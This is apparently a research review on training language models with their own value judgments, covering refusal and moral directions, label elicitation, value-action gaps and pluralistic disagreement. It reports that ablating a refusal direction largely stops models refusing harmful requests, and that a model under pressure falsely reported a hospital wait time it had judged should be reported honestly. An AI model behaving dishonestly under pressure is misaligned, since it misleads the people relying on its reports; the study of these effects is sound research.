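The hypothesis requires base models to already contain information about values. Young's main evidence is *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). For each of 13 chat models, the researchers computed the difference between its average internal activity on harmful requests and on harmless ones, and treated that difference as a direction. Removing the direction from a model's activity largely stopped it from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. In four base models, which don't refuse, activity lined up with the corresponding chat model's refusal direction much more on harmful requests than on harmless ones. The researchers concluded that safety training repurposes a direction that already exists.

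This shows that base models can tell a request for bomb instructions from a request for yoga tips. But Young's theory needs a direction that separates safe *responses* from unsafe ones. A labeler compares two replies to the same request, so recognizing the request as harmful doesn't help the labeler choose between them.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025) found less continuity in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. They extracted a refusal direction from the base model instead of borrowing the chat model's, and in Llama-3.1-8B the two directions had little in common. Removing the chat model's own direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, while removing the base model's direction cut them only to 95%. By contrast, the direction that separates true statements from false ones stayed much the same through later training. Both teams can be right, because harmful and harmless requests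 may differ along many directions, and the one that later controls refusal needn't be prominent in the base model.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tracked moral directions and the refusal direction through the training of OLMo-3-7B, whose intermediate checkpoints are public. Three directions that separate moral from neutral text formed early in pretraining. Their cosine similarity with their final pretraining form was 0.87 after 1,000 steps and ended at 0.999. Supervised fine-tuning then turned them by about 40 degrees, and later stages did not turn them further. The refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its counterpart in the base model, which suggests that it formed mostly in post-training.

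These results make refusal directions weak evidence for the hypothesis and moral directions better evidence. But a direction that separates moral text from neutral text shows only that the model can detect a moral subject, not that it can distinguish right from wrong. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) reports a similar progression in a smaller model, OLMo-2 1B. Simple classifiers could detect morally loaded words from the model's activations after about 1,000 training steps, and moral meaning that depends on a combination of words after about 5,000.

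Researchers who look for distinct moral concerns generally find several. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), Yu, Yi and colleagues studied care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity in 14 base and chat models. Each concern had its own direction in the models' activations. The arrangement of these directions emerged in pretraining, and post-training changed parts of it. Pushing a model's activations along these directions shifted its moral answers in predictable ways, so the model uses them. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026), six such directions in OLMo-2 1B settled into their arrangement early and continued to span about five dimensions. These results fit Young's version with several values better than the version with one.

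Models also don't all encode the same values. Christian and colleagues traced the difference between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models to the pretrained models' word probabilities. The same split between freedom and love appeared in all 21 pairings of chat models from the two families, and it generally grew with model size. If larger models encoded the true values more accurately, the split should have shrunk.

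### Retrieving moral judgments without human labels

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) is the closest test of the retrieval step. In it, base models mark moral claims true or false, such as the claim that it's polite to quit a job without notice. The method uses no human labels. It starts from a few random labels and searches for a full set in which the labels don't contradict one another and the model can easily predict each label from the rest.

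On everyday moral questions, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 65% with a plain prompt to 86% with this search. The gain was smaller on questions about which of two outcomes is more pleasant, where its accuracy rose from 52% to 60%. On a separate collection of everyday judgments, all four models reached at least 81%, and fine-tuning them on their own labels worked about as well as fine-tuning them on human labels.

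This is good evidence that base models contain moral knowledge that their ordinary answers don't reveal. It also counts against Young's assumption that a constitution points almost exactly at true values, since the plain prompt retrieved much less of this knowledge than the model had. However, the experiment didn't use a constitution, and it tested only judgments, so it doesn't show whether training on them would change a model's behavior. Crowdworkers supplied the answer key, so "accuracy" here means agreement with common opinion.

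### Whether models act against their own judgment

Researchers can directly test Young's claim that a model can know what is right without doing it by asking the model what someone should do and then putting it in that person's place. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) did this with 248 scenarios in *Principled Under Pressure*. In one, a hospital will lose a bonus that pays for three jobs unless it reports an average emergency-room wait below 30 minutes, and the real figure is 38. When asked what the administrator, Dana, should do, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently chose to report 38, but when told that it was Dana, it reported 29 in 20 of 32 attempts.

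In 19% of the scenarios where the model was at least sometimes tempted, it usually took an action it had judged wrong. That share fell to 10% when the researcher removed the pressure. The difference is uncertain when measured by majority choices, as here. A more precise measure, the probability the model gave to the wrong action, was 5.4 percentage points higher under pressure (95% interval 2.1 to 8.6). Part of the remaining gap between judgment and action reflects computation, because the model reasoned before judging but had to act immediately.

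Post-training determined whether models built on Llama-3.1-8B showed the gap. Meta's chat version acted against its own judgment under pressure, while Tulu 3, which another developer trained from the same pretrained weights, showed no detectable gap. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also showed none. Pretraining can't explain a difference between two models that share it, though Young attributes the gap to the scarcity of text about values in pretraining. A developer therefore has to test for the gap in the checkpoint that will do the labeling. If there is no gap, training the model on its own judgments may do little to improve this kind of conduct.

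When the two models with a gap reasoned about the stakes before acting, their actions moved closer to their own judgments. Reasoning before answering can therefore provide some of what self-feedback could teach them, though it makes their responses longer. But reasoning also made OLMo-3 more likely to follow a written rule in scenarios where doing so harmed someone who wasn't present. If labelers treat a constitution the same way, their labels will reflect its wording even where that conflicts with the values behind it.

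### How to test the hypothesis

There appears to be no published reply to Young and no experiment that tests the whole chain, from a constitution through the labels to a policy's behavior. The covariance condition suggests one:

1. Sample several responses to each prompt from the policy, and have people rate them for the value in question.
2. Have the labeler score the same responses under several constitutions, including one that should do harm and one about an unrelated quality.
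3. For each constitution, calculate the covariance between scores and ratings within each prompt, and average it over prompts.
4. Train one policy under each constitution with a strong KL penalty and otherwise identical settings, and have different people rate the results.

If the theory is right, the constitutions with the largest covariances should produce the largest gains, and those with negative covariances should make the policy worse. To test the stronger claim that a model judges values better than it acts on them, researchers would also have to check whether the labeler's scores track the ratings better than the policy's own log probabilities do. The first three steps need no training, so a developer can use them to reject a bad constitution before training a model with it.

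## Where self-judgment of values adds little or repeats a bias

To measure a generation–verification gap, developers need a standard of quality that doesn't come from the judge. In arithmetic, they can use an answer key. On questions of value, they have to choose a standard, and whether the same judge looks helpful or harmful can depend on which one they choose.

### Choosing a standard

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) sets three requirements for a verifier: its verdicts must track the truth, running it must take far less compute than writing an answer, and a policy trained against it must not be able to earn reward for false claims. The paper argues that such verifiers exist today only in formal domains, such as proofs, program execution and games with fixed rules.

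For values, developers have to fall back on agreement among people, a written policy or another model's verdicts. Suppose users ask how to tell a friend about a fault, and half of the policy's replies are blunt and half diplomatic. The judge picks the diplomatic reply from 70% of mixed pairs, so best-of-two raises the share of diplomatic replies from 50% to 60%. The gap then depends on whose preferences define quality:

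| Standard of quality | Gap in points |
|---|---|
| People, half of whom prefer diplomacy | 0 |
| People, 80% of whom prefer diplomacy | +6 |
| A written policy that asks for bluntness | −10 |
| Another model that always prefers diplomacy | +10 |

The six-point gain is an average. The share of replies that suit people who prefer diplomacy rises by 10 points, while the share that suits everyone else falls by 10.

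Even with a written policy, the model being trained may decide which answers comply. In *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), that model checks moral answers against human-written criteria supplied with the dataset. An answer earns +2.5 if the model is confident that it meets the criteria, −1 if the model detects a violation, and −0.5 if the model is unsure. For mathematics, the same project uses a program that compares each answer with the correct one.

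Using another model as the standard can make a shared prior look like a gain. If the labeler and the evaluator both learned to prefer diplomacy from similar text, the evaluator will rate a more diplomatic model as improved, whether or not people agree. Such preferences can also spread between models in ways that are hard to see. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's political and social leanings passed to smaller models trained on its outputs, even when the training material contained no explicit opinion questions.

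An evaluator from a different model family gives less protection here, because the families express similar values. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) turned 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice into 15,000 multiple-choice questions. Each option expressed one of the ten basic values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as security, achievement or benevolence. They counted how often ten models, five American and five Chinese, chose each value. The value profiles of every pair of models correlated at 0.99 or 1.00.

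Two models could have matching profiles and still disagree about many individual posts, since a profile contains only ten overall frequencies. Even so, people differed far more than the models did, with correlations between pairs of the 47 American participants ranging from −0.79 to 0.98. Some of that spread is noise, because each person answered only about 110 questions and gave the same answer to a repeated question 69% of the time. But people also varied widely on a standard values questionnaire, so noise probably doesn't explain all of it.

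### A direct test on moral dilemmas

Very few studies measure the gap on value judgments directly, by checking whether a model's own verdicts identify its better answers. The closest test of training appears to be *Consistency Is Not Validity*, by De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) at Google DeepMind, who hoped that rewarding a model for arguing well would improve its moral judgment.

They took 156 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels and used a logic program to confirm that no action could satisfy both conflicting duties. A small Gemma 4 model wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from an assigned ethical standpoint, such as utilitarianism. The same model, updated throughout training, then compared every pair of arguments in both orders. An argument's reward depended on how well it did in these comparisons, with a penalty for length.

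The model was a reasonable judge of arguments. On 15,000 pairs rated by crowdworkers, it gave the same verdict whichever argument came first about two-thirds of the time, and 78.5% of those verdicts matched the crowd's preference. Agreement was 93% where the crowd's preference was strongest but only 55% where it was weakest, so a judge like this adds least on the closest cases.

The table shows the policy's results on moral questions from outside its training data.

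| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gives indirect or hedged advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with the narrator, whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The policy became more decisive but no better at judging right and wrong. Its arguments used words such as "must" and "should" more often, and the reward favored those words more than any other stylistic feature the team measured. A developer who tested only for consistent verdicts would have concluded the training had worked.

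In terms of the covariance condition, the scores tracked argument quality, which had little or no useful relation to sound moral judgment. Putting four worked examples in the prompt made the untrained model more consistent than training did, and its verdicts changed 2.1% of the time. It also sided with the narrator less often, in 26.8% of cases, but accepted the user's framing in 29% of posts.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues saw the same divergence between consistency and judgment when they used synthetic dilemmas and when they trained the model's private reasoning along with its answers. They ran each version once, on one small model. They also never trained with a separate, fixed judge, so the cause could be the reward for arguing well rather than self-judgment. The judge compared the quality of arguments, so the experiment is weaker evidence about what would happen if a model labeled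 the verdicts themselves.

### When statements and choices differ

Other studies compare the values a model states with the choices it makes. Where they differ, self-feedback could train the model to make choices that match its stated values. This would be an improvement only if the stated values are a better guide to how the model should act than its current choices are.

In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) asked seven models whether they agreed with each of 56 values, such as loyalty and equality, in 132 settings (12 countries by 11 topics). They then separately had each model choose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it. The answer and the choice conflicted in 14% to 19% of the 7,392 cases, depending on the model.

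The study's main score, an F1 score for how well the two tasks agree on the values a model rejects, makes the conflict look larger. It averaged 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.18 for GPT-3.5. Only 20% to 30% of responses were rejections, so a modest number of conflicts lowers the score a lot.

The conflicts also ran in different directions. In 1,385 cases, GPT-3.5 chose an action that expressed a value it had rejected, and in 36 it chose an action that didn't express a value it had endorsed. For Claude Sonnet 4, 903 of 1,106 conflicts were of the second kind. Training each model to act on its statements would therefore make GPT-3.5 act on fewer of these values and Claude act on more. Removing an inconsistency isn't enough to make both changes corrections.

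Individual cases show why a model's stated value may be worse than its action. One model endorsed loyalty in a religious setting in the United States, then chose to publicly criticize members of its own group when it disagreed with them. Many people would prefer the action, depending on what those members had done. Another model rejected "social power" at work in India, then chose to make decisions for a team, delegate tasks and enforce deadlines. Shen and colleagues see a risk to human autonomy in this choice, though the description would also fit an ordinary manager.

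*Knowing But Not Doing* found that scores on a 40-item values questionnaire correlated only loosely with choices in the Reddit scenarios, at 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people. Some mismatch is to be expected, because the questionnaire covers values in general, while advice also depends on the facts of the case.

A second experiment in that study is closer to a generation–verification gap. Four models picked the action that best fit a named value with 88.7% accuracy on average. When Huang, Qin and colleagues asked them to answer as a person who held that value, accuracy fell by up to 3.9 points. The models were slightly better at recognizing a value in an action than at acting on it in a role. But the researchers had named the value, so the result doesn't show that a model can identify which value should take priority.

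The case for self-feedback is strongest when pressure makes a model act against a judgment it holds firmly. Reblitz-Richardson found that rewording a question changed OLMo-3's judgment in 30% of scenarios, so many stated judgments are too unstable to train on. The effect of pressure on the model's actions grew from 5.4 to 7.9 percentage points when the comparison included only scenarios where every wording led to the same judgment. Cases where a model firmly judges that honest reporting is right but then reports falsely are good targets for training.

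Even in that study, the outside standard came mostly from other models. Claude and GPT wrote the scenarios, and each labeled the ones the other had written. The author checked the labels by reading 24 scenarios, and no other human checked them. Relying on model labels matters little for a scenario about falsifying a hospital's waiting times, but it would matter much more for a dispute about loyalty or authority.

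### Narrower judgments than people's

When people disagree, a model's labels may also represent only the most common view. For *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, along with 51,776 verdicts from other users. They reworded the dilemmas to make them harder to recognize from training data, then asked models for as many verdicts on each as people had given.

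Models' verdicts closely matched people's when people agreed. When people were almost evenly split, the share of "acceptable" verdicts from a panel of ten models differed from the human share by about 30 percentage points. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, since a model that always gave the majority answer would be off by at most 10 points where at least 90% of people agreed, and by 40 to 50 points where the majority was below 60%. But the researchers also saw models repeatedly giving one verdict on divided cases, usually "acceptable".

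The models also gave a narrower range of reasons than people did. Russo and colleagues sorted the values mentioned in the explanations into 60 categories. The ten most common accounted for 81.6% of models' mentions but only 35.2% of people's. Autonomy alone made up 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Models and people shared nine of their ten most common values, so the models were relying far more heavily on values that were also common among people.

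This comparison is between a few models and a crowd, and any one person would also draw on fewer values than a crowd. The narrowness still matters for training, because a single labeler can judge every response a policy learns from, and that policy may advise very many people.

Self-feedback can narrow a policy further even if the policy starts out perfectly representative. Suppose 60% of people find some behavior acceptable, and so do 60% of the policy's answers. If each round of training rewards the log probability of an answer, with a KL penalty of $\beta=1$, the share of "acceptable" answers changes as follows:

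$$60\%\;\to\;69\%\;\to\;84\%\;\to\;96\%$$

Three rounds remove almost all of the minority view.

Experiments with human opinions show a similar effect. Liu, Xu and colleagues trained three base models on survey questions where two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They varied each group's share of the training answers from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps. On questions the training had covered, the models became more one-sided than the data. Letting the models reason before answering reduced this exaggeration, but they still followed whichever group the data favored.

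DPO with balanced survey labels also did little to undo a preference the model already had. Restoring balance could require a clear majority of answers from the opposing group. If a model with a political leaning labeled its own data, its labels would probably lean the same way, so it is unlikely to supply the opposing answers that DPO needs.

A labeler that has been through alignment training may have lost some of its base model's variety in values before any self-feedback begins. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites work in which base models were closer to the spread of human values than the same models after alignment training. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites a comparison of 21 models with 15,000 people in five countries, in which the models' preferences varied much less than the people's.

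Model labels may still be good enough when a developer wants broadly typical American priorities. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, the average model's choices had a correlation of 0.99 with those of the average participant. Models can also apply a wider range of values when prompted. Russo's team sampled sets of values from people's explanations and told models to judge each dilemma by them. The average difference from people's verdicts fell from 22 points to 8, and the share of mentions going to the top ten values fell from 81.6% to 51.3%. However, the models needed data from people to determine how often to use the less common values.

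### What a label can stand for

Whether a model's label is good enough depends on what the label is for. Coyne distinguishes three roles. In *extension*, labelers apply the designers' views to cases the designers have no time to judge. In *evidence*, a label is a reason to believe something about the world or about what a community thinks. In *authority*, a label helps settle a question because of who gave it, much as a vote does.

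A model's own labels are most easily used for extension. Designers can label a sample of cases themselves, compare the model's labels with theirs, and overrule it when they differ. OpenAI similarly checked human labelers for InstructGPT, an early assistant, screening out most applicants who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. High agreement shows that the model applies the designers' view, but it doesn't show whether that view is right.

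A model's label can also be evidence of a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is dangerous, provided the model's labels are correlated with the fact. More labels from the same model add much less evidence than labels from independent people. If 101 judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 98% of the time when they judge independently, but only 60% of the time when they all make the same mistakes.

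Coyne argues that developers measuring a community's views should record the proportion of people who hold each view, because the disagreement is part of what they are trying to measure. A label that gives only the most common view discards that disagreement. The 30-point errors on divided dilemmas suggest that asking a model for repeated verdicts is a poor substitute for a survey.

A model's own labels cannot have authority, however accurate they become. According to Coyne, labelers have authority only as a representative group whose decisions the developer has agreed to respect. A model that perfectly predicted such a group's decision would provide excellent evidence of what the group would decide, but the group itself would not have made the decision.

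A model can still carry out a group's decisions. In Collective Constitutional AI, a representative group chooses the principles and a model applies them, so its labels extend the group's judgment instead of the company's. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) describes another approach, Moral Graph Elicitation, which interviews people with a language model's help and combines their values into a written target that they endorse. In both cases, the group should also check a sample of the labels.

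Coyne warns that developers can obscure their responsibility by presenting labelers as independent while steering what they say. Self-feedback makes this easy, because a company could write a constitution, have its model apply it, and describe the result as the model's impartial moral judgment.

### The human input each kind of question needs

| Question | What the model's own labels can do | Human input |
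|---|---|---|
| Clear harms | Apply a written policy to new cases | The policy, a sample of the designers' labels, and experts on factual risks |
| Contested dilemmas | Check whether an answer is clear and covers the views people have listed | A representative group's verdicts, with disagreement recorded, or its decision about how the model should respond |
| Culture-specific norms | Find cases that local people should judge | Labels from members of each community |

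Self-judgment of values is most useful for clear harms, because people mostly agree about them, models tend to agree with people, and the model being trained may be failing to use what it knows. Developers still need human labels for borderline cases and for cases where following the written policy would hurt someone.

**Contested dilemmas.** People first have to decide what a good response would do. *VALUEFLOW* lists several possible aims: presenting the full range of reasonable answers, adopting a perspective the user requests, or giving each answer as often as a particular population would. For politically controversial questions, Coyne recommends letting a representative group decide. The model can then check its own drafts against the chosen aim, as the fiction-writing model did with a rubric written by people. Asking the model to pick the right side would substitute its priors for agreement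 that people haven't reached.

**Culture-specific norms.** Translating the prompt is unlikely to make a model answer from a local point of view. When Huang, Qin and colleagues gave the values questionnaire in English and Chinese, each model's two sets of answers correlated at 0.95 or higher. They also found a close match between models and people, but all the participants were born and lived in the United States, so the result doesn't show whether models match people in other countries.

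Shen's team found limited evidence that outsiders can miss harms. Two AI experts rated 96% of actions as harmless, while annotators from the relevant cultures rated only 80% that way. The two groups checked different samples, and the annotators saw just 90 actions from 12 countries, so the size of the difference is uncertain. A usable test would need enough people from each community to also show disagreements within it.

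Before training on any of these questions, developers can have several groups rate the same responses and calculate the gap for each group. If the gap is positive for every group, self-feedback will probably help them all. If it is positive for some and negative for others, training will favor the groups with a positive gap, and people should decide whether that is acceptable before training starts.
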